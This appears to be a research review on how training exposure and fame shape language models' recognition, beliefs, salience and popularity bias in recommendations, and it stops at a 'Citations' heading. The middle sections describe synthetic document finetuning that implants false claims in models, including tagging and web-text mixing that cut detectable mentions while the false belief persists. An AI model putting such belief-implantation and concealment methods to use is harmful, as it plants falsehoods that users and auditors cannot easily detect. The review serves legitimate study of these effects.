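Winners of elite competitions scored surprisingly low. Gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, compared with 0.40 for a sample of working researchers. The contributors listed in the report on GPT-5's safety testing averaged 0.09, although GPT-5 is among the most discussed models in the world. Researchers with prize-winning papers averaged 0.53, and people who invented a named AI method averaged 0.65. Winners of the Nobel, Turing and Fields prizes scored above 0.95.

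Li and Shi argue that models recognize people through named things that others write about. A named method appears in every paper that uses it, while a medal gives writers nothing further to discuss. But the gap between medalists and researchers comes partly from sampling, because the researchers all had between 500 and 30,000 citations and many medalists may never have published anything. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. GPT-5.1, which applied a stricter standard on a smaller sample, put medalists at 0.03 and researchers at 0.18, though the order stayed the same.

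Comparing makers with what they made fits the argument better, because each pair concerns a single piece of work. In 7 of 10 pairs, the product or company scored higher than the person. Tianshou, a software library, scored 0.78, and its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. A quarter of the answers about Weng mentioned Tianshou, but no answer about Tianshou mentioned Weng. The exceptions were well-known people. Andrej Karpathy scored 0.86 and his nanoGPT scored 0.78, while Mira Murati scored 0.78 and her company, Thinking Machines Lab, scored 0.17. When Li and Shi added the name of the product or company to the question about its maker, the maker's score changed by −0.01 on average, so the models weren't just failing to connect a person they knew with the right project.

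Two Chinese-language websites are the clearest cases of something being famous or widely used but not recognized by models. At its peak, tuixue.online, which tracked appointments for American visas, had close to a million users, but it scored 0.39. A popular site for reviewing university courses, icourse.club, scored 0.14. Li and Shi attribute the low scores to people telling one another what the sites did without naming them, which left little text containing the names. If they are right, a model's familiarity with something depends more on how much is written about it than on how many people use it. But these are two hand-picked examples, and they had no counts of how often training text mentions either site.

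Academic reputation shows a weaker version of the same gap. Neither citations nor the h-index (the largest number $h$ such that a researcher has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each) explained more than about 22% of the variation in researchers' scores. In Li's earlier study, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), the two together explained about 35%. In that study, no researcher with fewer than 50 citations was recognized more than 15% of the time, but having many citations did not guarantee recognition.

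Results also differed by university. Computer scientists at MIT averaged 0.79 and those at Berkeley 0.76, and both groups did better than researchers at the University of California's San Diego and Irvine campuses with citations in the same range. Li and Shi attribute this to the greater amount of English writing about people at prominent universities, such as newsletters, podcasts and tutorials. They didn't measure that writing, and their citation range, 500 to 30,000, is so wide that researchers within it could still differ greatly in output. A department's reputation may also reflect work that isn't captured in citations.

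Li and Shi also compared recognition with page views. Among actors who had a Wikipedia article, the correlation was 0.83, but among computer science faculty it was 0.11. For actors, then, public attention and recognition by models largely coincide, and a study of actors could hardly tell exposure from fame. Professors would make a better test, because models know some of them well whom the public seldom looks up. They are also a harder group to study, since two thirds of all the names Li and Shi looked up, including most of the researchers, had no article at all. (Li is also one of the people scored, at 0.22.)

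### Asking models which names they know best

If models have a general sense of which names are famous, that sense might influence their answers to questions about other things. Li and Shi tested this by asking GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two names they knew more specific facts about. The models could also answer that they knew both equally well or recognized neither. The test had 3,350 pairs, made from 400 real names and 30 invented ones. Li and Shi used the answers to rank the names for each model, with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties.

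The three rankings correlated with each other at 0.90 to 0.91, and each correlated at 0.72 to 0.76 with the share of the 36 models that knew a name. But among the names a model demonstrably knew, its ranking had almost no correlation (−0.09 to 0.04) with how well that model had described them. Li and Shi conclude that the rankings reflected how widely known a name is and that the models had little insight into their own knowledge.

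This would be a case of fame replacing the quantity that a question asks about, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. The agreement between models is weak evidence because they probably know more about famous names, so accurate answers would also follow fame. The near-zero correlation is more striking, but it relies on a poor measure of knowledge. Each model described each name once and was scored on how much of a reference answer it covered, and covering the reference answer is easier for some names than others. Li and Shi warn that these scores do not measure how much a model knows about one name compared with another.

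The best test comes from pairs in which the model knew one name but not the other, more famous one. The models followed fame, choosing the more famous name, at most 9% of the time. GPT-5.5 usually chose the name it knew, and the other two did so in about a third of cases. All three often declined to choose. These percentages are rough because there were only 26, 14 and 69 such pairs for the three models. Still, fame seems to have made the models less willing to choose the name they knew, but seems rarely to have made them claim knowledge they lacked. They preferred an invented name to one they knew in just 1 of 684 pairs.

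### Changing the counts

Unlike the studies above, which used existing training text, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the text in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They trained small models from scratch to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. OLMo-2's training text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil has about 15 times the area. But across 215 countries and territories, the logarithms of mentions and area have a correlation of 0.62, so choosing the place mentioned more often is often correct.

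The models had 163 million parameters and learned from 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with generated sentences that gave correct comparisons. At regular points in training, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from three factors: which country the text had mentioned more often so far, which one came first in the question, and the countries' true areas. They then removed each factor in turn to see how much worse the predictions became.

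When generated sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the language models' choices first followed frequency, most strongly after about 200 training steps. This effect had mostly faded by step 1,000. The choices then followed the order of the names in the question, and finally the true areas. When generated sentences made up 0.01% of the text or were absent, the models never learned to compare areas and kept relying on order. At 1%, their choices went straight from following frequency to following area.

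Chan and colleagues then selected passages so that the text mentioned every country about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and nearly disappeared when the generated sentences were balanced too. The models also learned to compare areas sooner. The same happened with comparisons of GDP. This is causal evidence that mentioning some names more often than others can make a model prefer the frequent ones, and that enough text about the question can largely replace that preference.

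In models trained on ordinary, uneven text, the preference shrank but never disappeared. Late in training, the models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name. Some of that gap may arise because frequently mentioned countries tend to be larger, so pairs in which the more frequent country is the smaller one may be closer in area and harder to judge.

The same phases appeared in the larger OLMo-2 models, which had learned only from natural text. At the first published checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, which covered subjects from universities to films. The 32-billion and 13-billion-parameter models later learned to compare countries by area, while the two smaller models kept relying on the order of the names. Chan and colleagues did not alter the text these models learned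 from, so they have no causal evidence at that scale.

They acknowledge another weakness in their experiment. To even out the number of mentions, they had to choose different passages, perhaps fewer about American politics and more about fruit from Madagascar, so the subject matter changed along with the counts. As in the earlier comparisons of rivers and stadiums, none of the questions was about importance.

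An experiment could settle the question by training matched models on corpora that differ only in how often they mention particular events. Researchers could invent a deadly event A and a far less deadly event B, so that neither had any fame in the world. One model's training text would mention A in 500 documents and B in 50,000, and the other model's would reverse those numbers. Every document would state the same facts in varied words and avoid calling either event famous or important. Researchers would then ask both models to state the death tolls, say which event did more harm, and list the major events of the year.

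If both models gave the correct death tolls but different answers about which event did more harm, exposure would have displaced importance in their judgments. If only their lists differed, exposure would have affected salience alone. A second pair of models could be trained on text that mentions the two events equally often but describes A as world-famous for one model and B as world-famous for the other. Comparing the two pairs would show whether repetition or reported fame has more influence.

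Most of the methods needed to separate the effect of training exposure from that of fame already exist. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find the documents relevant to a question, edit them, and repeat part of a model's training from a saved checkpoint so that only the edits differ. Tests on factual knowledge and gender bias supported a link between which words appear together and what a model learns, but the documents identified as relevant didn't fully account for the model's behavior. *Hubble* (2025) trained pairs of matched models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as 500 billion tokens. It added passages such as biographies to the training text of one model in each pair and measured how well the models memorized them. Asking the same models which people in the biographies mattered most would be a small addition.

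The hardest part would be changing how often each event is mentioned without changing anything else. If the 50,000 documents about B were copies of one another, the model might memorize their wording without learning much about the event. If writers varied the documents enough to prevent this, they would probably add details, so B would have more detail as well as more mentions.

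## Whether prominence can change while belief stays the same

If salience and truth are separate, it should be possible to make a model mention an event more often without changing what it believes about the event. Repeating claims about the event is a poor test of this, because repetition also affects belief.

### Repetition and belief

People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Zhang and Schwarz (2020), in *Truth from familiar turns of phrase*, cite an average effect of about half a standard deviation. Psychologists usually explain that a familiar claim is easier to process and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. The earlier material doesn't have to support the claim. In one experiment, people who had read that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open became more likely to accept that crocodiles sleep with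 their eyes closed. Zhang and Schwarz found that familiar wording can be enough to make a new claim seem truer. English news text tends to put "more than" before large numbers and "less than" before small ones, and people more readily accepted new claims that followed this pattern.

Frequent text can also lead a model to give wrong answers. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, had GPT-J complete factual sentences and counted how many documents in its training text contained the subject together with each possible answer. In 38% of its errors, the model chose a word that appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For example, it gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs instead of Nokia. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

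The model's error in naming Google as the owner of Bell Labs may come from the prominence of Google's name in that context and not from a repeated falsehood. Kang and Choi counted how often words appeared together, not how often a claim was made, and most of the documents that mentioned both companies probably didn't state that Google owned Bell Labs. The result therefore may not show that models side with the more frequent of two conflicting claims, although researchers sometimes cite it as evidence of this. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu) argues that models fine-tuned on a limited amount of text tend to learn which words go together instead of the facts that connect them.

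Accuracy also depends on how often the subject of a question appears without the answer. *Popular but Wrong* compared questions whose subject and answer appeared together about equally often. Models were more accurate when these joint mentions made up a larger share of all mentions of the subject.

Belief does not depend on frequency alone. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on text in which every problem appeared twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct answer half the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer 59.0% of the time, although models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. Correct answers presumably share a pattern that random errors lack, so the preference might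 disappear if the errors were consistent with one another.

A model can come to believe a claim that never appeared in its training text. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts stated in a specially marked part of the prompt, then tested them on facts that were not in the training. The rate of belief rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

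*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) compared how 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3 rated short statements. An earlier encounter with a statement, such as rating how interesting it was, raised later ratings of its truth but not of its importance, for both the people and the model. This is almost the opposite of the worry that repetition makes an event seem more important while the facts about it stay right.

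The result does not hold for every model. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four newer models five social media feeds that all contained the same statement, then asked them to rate that statement and three new ones. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements higher for truth, importance, interest and sentiment. The paper classifies the effect in Gemma-3-4B as specific to truth, though a simpler analysis found some increase in its other ratings too. Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated statements slightly higher for truth but lower on the more evaluative scales. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings.

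In both studies the repetition took place within a prompt, so the models' training exposure never changed. To separate training's effect on salience from its effect on belief, researchers have to change what a model learns and measure both effects.

### Implanting a claim

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted claims in language models through *synthetic document finetuning*, which is further training on generated documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. They started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, proposed specific examples of each kind, and wrote and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. In most experiments, they used these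 documents to implant a single claim in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested 24 false claims, ranging from the plausible (that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022) to the blatantly wrong (that gravity follows an inverse cube law).

The answer depends on how belief is measured. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which studies training on mixtures of true and false versions of facts, defines a model's belief as its preference between a true and a false continuation of the same prompt. Prominence could be mistaken for belief under this measure, because a phrase that a model produces more readily is also a more probable continuation. Slocum and colleagues used a wider range of tests. If a model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they might ask it to write code for a smart oven, or ask it about safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also had another model argue against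 the claim for four turns, and told the trained model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. Most of the implanted claims survived these challenges, but the blatantly false ones were fragile.

Models trained on more documents about a claim believed it more. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the least plausible claims needed the most. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number at 40,000 but generated the documents from fewer distinct prompts, making them less varied, models answered direct questions about the claim nearly as well but were much less likely to apply it in indirect tasks.

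The credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference. A notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened belief only in the blatantly false claims. The models could recognize the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but training on the documents still made them believe the more plausible claims. Repeated exposure can therefore create a belief even when the documents are labeled as misleading.

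### Mentions without relevance

Training on the synthetic documents alone also made models mention the implanted subject much more often than the original model did, including in answers to distantly related questions. For example, one set of documents falsely claimed that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and won unanimous support for approval, when in fact its approval was controversial. A model trained on them might offer Relyvrio as an example when asked how American regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, or bring it up in advice about a career in healthcare policy. The researchers counted every mention, whether or not the statement about the drug was true, so this result measures salience and not belief.

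Slocum and colleagues then told models that they had recently learned some false information and asked what it was. On some subjects, the models named the implanted claim. They named it about as often when the information was described as true. If the answers had depended on whether the models believed the claim, the two rates should have differed. The researchers conclude that the models named the claim because it was salient.

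This is a good reason to treat prominence and perceived truth as separate, but it is not a clear case of prominence replacing the criterion in a question. The task required the models to identify what they had recently learned as well as whether it was true, and a subject's prominence is reasonable evidence of recent training on it. A question about which event killed more people gives no such reason to rely on prominence.

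The researchers also found that they could uncover an implanted claim more easily by asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs. This worked because the synthetic documents used words that express surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. What writers say about a subject, as well as how often they mention it, can affect which questions lead a model to bring it up.

### Fewer mentions with the belief intact

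Slocum and colleagues tried several ways to make models mention the implanted subject less. The simplest was to add 40,000 ordinary web texts, one for each synthetic document. This worked better when they also put a short tag in front of every synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss, so the model was not trained to produce it.

This should help because the training objective rewards a model for matching how often each continuation follows a given context. If all the training documents are synthetic, they are all about Relyvrio, and a model can learn to bring it up everywhere. Adding an equal number of web texts lowers the probability that a document is about Relyvrio, judged from its start, to about one half. If the synthetic documents are also tagged, every document with the tag is about Relyvrio and almost none of the others are. A model that fitted this text perfectly would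 write about Relyvrio after the tag and rarely mention it otherwise.

Combining web text with a masked tag reduced mentions of the implanted claim in most of the tests and almost eliminated the models' ability to name it when asked what they had learned, but did not strongly affect belief. The training objective did not guarantee that belief would persist without the tag, because a model could have learned to treat the claim as true only after the tag. The models still relied on the claim in the belief tests, which did not use the tag.

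Without the web text, mentions of the implanted subject increased again. Including the tag in the loss weakened belief, especially in the tests of indirect consequences. Some other methods, which excluded larger parts of each document from the loss, also weakened belief somewhat. Even with the best method, models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

Reducing the number of synthetic documents from 40,000 to 8,000 also cut mentions sharply, but it weakened belief as well. The number of documents affected both salience and belief, while the tag and the web text affected mainly salience. The model saw the same 40,000 documents with and without the tag and web text. These results are the best direct evidence that prominence can change while belief stays nearly the same.

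An even more direct test would be to train a model on thousands of documents about something it already holds true. Its belief would have little room to change, so any rise in mentions would come from salience alone. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 true facts in a smaller model as a control in a test of its internal representations. Counting how often that model mentioned them would take little extra work.

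### Traces inside the model

Some of the same researchers looked for this prominence inside models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models further trained on a narrow subject or task, including 20 with implanted false claims. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the further training, and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens.

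They then used a method that converts activations into related words. Depending on the model and the type of training, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the subject of the training. Adding the same difference to a model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts made its answers resemble the training documents. An automated investigator given these results and five prompts per model identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

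Minder and colleagues suspect this is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the difference from the activations of three models. All three then did worse at predicting the synthetic documents, and two did better at predicting ordinary web text. The result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear because its activations had changed in many other ways.

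Adding even one web text for every ten synthetic documents shrank the traces substantially, although synthetic documents still made up 91% of the training set. The traces would hardly have shrunk if their strength simply reflected the subject's share of the documents. A few counterexamples may be enough for training to penalize a model that represents cakes all the time. With two web texts for every synthetic document, attempts to steer the models' answers toward the subject had almost no effect.

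Belief declined along with the traces more in some models than in others. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the level of an ordinary model at the lowest ratio of web text, but belief in the false claims also declined. Belief declined considerably less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B.

### Surprising text

How far a text's contents spread in a model depends on more than how many times the model sees the text. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using Outlandish, a collection of 1,320 short texts that each end in one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion" or "electrician". The texts include plain facts, falsehoods, fantasies and jumbled words. The researchers trained a separate copy of a model on each text by putting the text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training data.

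One text described joy as a feeling most often associated with the color vermilion. After learning it, a model wrote that polluted water can be vermilion, and also gave that color for sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this *priming*. They measured it for a keyword $k$ by comparing its probability before and after training, averaged over a set of unrelated prompts $T$ on the same theme:

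$$S = \operatorname{average}_{T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid T)}\right].$$

A score of 10 means the keyword became ten times as likely on average. The best predictor of the score was how surprising the keyword had been in its own text before training. Keywords that the model had given a probability above about one in a thousand caused very little priming. Below that, the more surprising the keyword, the stronger the priming. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, during both instruction training and continued training on Wikipedia.

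The relationship appeared within each keyword, where all 110 texts were scored on the same test prompts. It therefore doesn't arise simply because a ratio can rise further from a lower starting probability. The researchers also tested the relationship by rewriting the 48 texts that caused the most priming, adding intermediate descriptions that led up to the keyword and made it less surprising. This cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts.

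Another method worked even better in PaLM 2. When Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the changes to the model's weights, the priming score fell by a median of 96%, while the model's memory of the text stayed largely intact. As with the tagged documents, a model could retain what it had learned while using it much less in other contexts.

Priming also shows that prominence and belief are not fully separate. A model that calls polluted water vermilion is wrong about the color of water, even though the claim it was trained on was about joy. Extra prominence can make a model answer incorrectly when a question has a definite answer, much as "Google" displaced "Nokia" in GPT-J's answer about Bell Labs. If many answers are acceptable, as with a request for major events, extra prominence could change which ones the model lists without adding an error.

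Unusual events don't necessarily become prominent after less coverage than ordinary ones, because a text is less surprising to a model each time the model learns from something similar. After hundreds of articles about event B, another one would probably not be very surprising.

### What models keep in a summary

Another way to measure salience is to have a model summarize a document at several lengths and see what it leaves out of the shorter summaries. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, with 13 models and four kinds of text: clinical trial abstracts, related-work sections of computer science papers, discussion sections of astrophysics papers, and meeting transcripts. The models summarized each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. For each kind of text, the researchers listed questions that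 its documents typically answer, such as what treatment a trial tested. They treated a question as more salient if the summaries kept more of the document's answer to it.

Trienes and colleagues measured salience within a document given to the model, so their study cannot show the effect of how often something appeared in training. It does bear on whether a model's choices match its stated judgments. They asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5, and asked 18 experts to do the same. The table shows the average correlations across the four kinds of text, with a baseline that selected material at random.

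| Comparison | Average of the models | GPT-4o | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in repeated runs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Ratings in repeated runs | 0.45 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Ratings and choices | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Choices and experts' ratings | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Ratings and experts' ratings | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The models chose consistently, but the 0.98 overstates this, because random selection also scored 0.92, probably because some answers are easier than others for any summary to cover. A stricter comparison, which checked whether summaries from repeated runs included the same individual claims, gave agreement of about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Asking the models what mattered was a poor way to predict what they would keep. Self-reports were similarly weak in the NameRank test, where models seemed to answer by fame when asked which names they knew best.

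The models' choices matched the experts' ratings barely better than random selection did. GPT-4o's own ratings matched them much better than its summaries did. In the clinical trials, for example, three physicians all rated statistically significant results 5 out of 5, the highest importance. The models' ratings averaged 4.0, but their summaries covered these results at a level equivalent to 2.5. This fits the view that models have learned more than their answers show, although the cause here can't be how famous a name is.

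The experts are an imperfect standard. They often disagreed with one another (their average correlation was 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics), and they rated questions without writing summaries. But the models also matched the experts only weakly on the kinds of text where the experts agreed more.

Trienes and colleagues also found that models did not simply favor what documents of a given kind usually contain. Only 26% of the trial abstracts reported adverse effects, but when an abstract did, the summaries consistently kept some of that information. A model can evidently cover an uncommon subject when the document it is summarizing includes it, but a request for the year's major events comes with no such document.

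### From finetuning to pretraining

In the most diluted mixture that Minder and colleagues tested, one text in three was still a synthetic document about the implanted claim. Event B's 50,000 articles, at 500 tokens each, would total 25 million tokens, or about one token in 300,000 in a corpus of 7.4 trillion, the size of the one behind the OLMo models in the previous section. The rest of that corpus would include a vast number of texts unrelated to B, and Minder and colleagues weakened the traces they measured by mixing in far fewer unrelated texts. Ordinary pretraining is therefore unlikely to make a model bring up B in answers about baking or careers.

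Minder and colleagues provide some direct support for this. They found minimal or no traces after the kind of broad further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and weaker but partly detectable traces after training on a wider specialist field.

The Outlandish experiments are somewhat closer to pretraining. The relationship between surprise and priming appeared even when a text occurred in only one of every 50 batches, or one in 400 training examples. When the text occurred in one of every 20 batches, three presentations were enough to produce it. But one in 400 is still far more concentrated than the coverage of any single event in pretraining data, and the researchers tested the models soon after training them on the text. In pretraining, a model might process trillions more tokens before anyone asks it a question.

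The dependence of salience on context probably does carry over. A model may be no more likely to mention event B in a conversation about baking, yet name it first when asked for major events, because the corpus often mentions B in discussions of major events. The finetuning experiments cannot show how large this effect is. They are a better guide to what happens when developers update a finished model with a small collection of recent news. Minder and colleagues found that narrow training left readable traces even when they compared the result with a version of the model from before its chat training. A few heavily covered stories in such an update could therefore stand out more than they would in a full corpus.

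## Whether the bias reaches recommendations and citations

People ask language models what to buy, what to watch and which papers to cite. A preference for familiar names therefore hurts the companies and researchers that a model omits. Studies of such requests appear to disagree about whether models favor famous names, largely because they compare the models' answers with different baselines.

### Which brands models name

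Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, audited how GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar answer shopping questions in prose. The researchers built 80 questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose, from phrases that people in Italy type into Google. The questions covered insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. The researchers asked each question ten times in every combination of settings, with and without web search and with and without a short description of the buyer, for a total of 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by monthly Google searches for its name in Italy.

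The study covered 1,176 brands that at least one system had named five or more times. In all three systems, brands that people searched for more came up more often. With web search on, the top fifth of brands received about 28% to 56% of all mentions, or of all links to brands' own websites, which is 1.4 to 2.8 times the average per brand.

Web search did not weaken the pattern. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. Gemini searched in only 44% of the cases where it could, so many of its answers came from memory even when search was available, but the other two models searched almost every time. Familiarity with a brand may also affect what the models search for. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first query, before it had seen any results, compared with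 7% of the least popular. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%.

Two months earlier, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, had found very limited evidence of popularity bias. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands in each of five categories: cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and cruises. The prompts gave no further detail, and the models could not search the web. Each model answered 40 times per category. The researchers took most of their brands from market data, so they could see which ones the models left out. Several large brands did not appear in any of the 240 lists for their category, including Black+Decker and Craftsman drills, Philips and Braun coffee makers, and L.L.Bean jackets.

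Malthouse and colleagues measured popularity by a brand-strength score that the research company Kantar calls salience, though it describes consumers, not models. The two cruise lines with the highest scores, Carnival and Royal Caribbean, did well in the models' lists. But Disney, with a score of 111, rarely appeared, while Viking, with 70, ranked high. In most of the other categories, the score had little relation to the models' choices.

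The two studies agree much better when both measure fame by Google searches. Malthouse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between search interest and how prominently the models recommended a brand, and search interest was a better predictor than advertising, news coverage, online conversation or Wikipedia page views. The rank correlations in the Italian audit were no higher than 0.47. Unlike search data, the Kantar score exists only for leading brands, and any measure of fame predicts less when all the candidates are famous.

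The missing brands are also weaker evidence against a preference for fame than they seem. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi each appeared in every list of drills, which left no room for a sixth brand. A model that always named the five brands most common in its training text would also omit Craftsman if Craftsman ranked sixth. The omissions do show that the brands a model recommends most often differ from the public's favorites. For drills and jackets, the models leaned toward premium brands such as Milwaukee and Arc'teryx. Perhaps enthusiasts write more about an Arc'teryx jacket than other people write about one from Eddie Bauer, in which case frequency in training text would explain the recommendations better than public fame does. Neither study counted mentions in training text, so this is a guess.

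The Italian audit could not have found such omissions, because the researchers counted only brands that appeared in the answers. The true relationship with popularity is steeper than the published one if most of the excluded brands are obscure, and shallower if many are large. The markets also differ, because questions about holiday villages in southern Italy have many local answers, unlike questions about cordless drills. No one has put the same questions to models in both markets, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

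Both groups found that a brand's fame mattered less when the request was more detailed. When the request didn't describe the buyer, a brand with ten times as many searches as another appeared in 0.98 more answers per hundred. When it did, the difference was 0.80 to 0.89, depending on the description. In the American categories, Craftsman went from no lists to 35% of them when the request described a home hobbyist or another specific buyer, and L.L.Bean went from none to 5%. When the researchers used phrases from the two companies' own marketing, both brands appeared in more than 80% of lists, so the models had evidently learned about these brands but left them out of most answers to the other requests.

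### What a name is worth beside a full description

If a prompt describes the products, the model doesn't have to recall any names, so researchers can test how much a name affects its judgment. In the first of three experiments in *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) showed GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and nine had invented names. The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials, compared with the 10% expected from random choice.

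This dominance disappeared when the products differed. In two-product choices, the real brand won only 2 to 5% of the time if the invented one had clearly better specifications. Even with the smallest advantage Chu and Hou tested, the invented brand won 64 to 80% of the time, depending on whether the advantage was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. These figures are averages across models that differed widely. When the smallest advantage was in rating, GPT-4o-mini chose the invented brand 92% of the time, Gemini 83% and Claude only 22%.

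Across a larger set of trials, the products' qualities explained 82.4% of the variation in rank and the brand name explained 1.2%. But the name made a large difference among products of medium quality, where the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten and the invented brands 5.6. The name's overall share was small partly because the researchers also included products of high and low quality, which ranked near the top and bottom whatever their names. Another reason is that only one product in ten had a real name. The published averages imply that the name's share would have been about 3% if half of them had.

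Monaco and colleagues ran a stricter test with real product pages. For 24 of their questions, they gave four models five pages to rank, then replaced the brand and product names on one page with invented ones and changed nothing else. That page's average rank worsened from 3.21 to 3.65, a loss of 0.44 places. The effect is much smaller than in the skincare test, as one would expect when the pages differ in substance.

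The researchers also put the names of other real brands on the same page. The better-known brand had at least four times as many Google searches as the less-known one but ranked only 0.05 places higher, a difference that chance could explain. Even the less-known brand, though, ranked 0.19 places above an invented one. Putting one company's name on a description of another's product might hide an effect of fame, but the two real brands again did about equally well in the 15 questions where the researchers could also use each brand's own product name.

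This resembles the recognition heuristic in people, and it is consistent with the familiarity signal inside models, which mainly separates real names from invented ones. If this interpretation is right, popular brands gain their advantage in open answers mostly when a model recalls candidates, and gain little when it compares descriptions of brands it already knows. The controlled test supports this only for brands that models had already mentioned in answer to the same questions, so an obscure real brand might do worse.

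Both groups also rewrote the descriptions, and the models responded much more to apparent facts than to style. Rewriting the Italian pages in a more fluent or authoritative style, without changing any facts, moved them up about 0.02 places. In the skincare experiments, adding made-up claims about dermatologists and a clinical trial let an invented brand beat the real one 73% of the time.

### Films

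Conventional recommendation systems learn from records of what people have clicked, bought or rated, which contain more data about popular items. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, tested whether language models, whose training text presumably contains more about famous films, favour popular items more than conventional systems do. They gave four models the viewing histories of users in MovieLens, a public collection of 10 million film ratings, and asked them to recommend ten more films to each user.

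They took the number of ratings $\phi$ as a film's popularity and defined bias by comparing the films a system recommends with those the user has watched:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{average}_{\text{recommended}}(\log \phi) - \operatorname{average}_{\text{watched}}(\log \phi).$$

A value of zero means the recommendations are as popular as the user's usual choices. The logarithm is needed because a few blockbusters have so many ratings that an ordinary average would depend mostly on whether one of them was in the sample. The hit rate in the table is the standard measure of accuracy, based on whether the ten recommendations include films the researchers held back from the user's history.

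| System | Hit rate | Popularity bias |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular films for everyone | 1.4% | 1.455 |
| Films similar to those watched | 28.2% | 0.957 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 0.682 |
| Films that similar users watched | 41.1% | 0.630 |
| Claude 1 | 5.7% | 0.565 |
| GPT-4 | 8.1% | 0.392 |
| Claude 2.1 | 5.4% | 0.377 |
| Random films | 0.1% | −4.020 |

Three of the four language models had less popularity bias than either of the conventional methods that personalize their recommendations, but none was free of it. (*Incumbent Advantage* reports this comparison backwards in its review of earlier work.) Assuming the bias was measured with natural logarithms, GPT-4's typical recommendation had about 1.5 times as many ratings as the user's typical film, compared with 1.9 times for the method based on similar users.

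The language models were also far less accurate, partly because they saw only one user's history while the conventional methods learned from everyone's. Low bias is not much of an achievement without accuracy, since picking films at random produces a strong bias toward obscure ones. The bias measurement is also flawed because, on average, about one recommendation in ten did not match a valid film in the collection. Some of these may have been real films too obscure to be included, and leaving them out would make the models look more biased toward popular films than they were.

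These models are now old, and the closest later test concerns explanations of recommendations. In *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, Hasami and Mansoury (2025) used a small language model to remove uncharacteristic items from users' histories before another program explained its recommendations. The explanations then came slightly closer to the popularity level of the items each user usually chooses, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. This leaves open whether current models still have less popularity bias than conventional systems.

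### Citations
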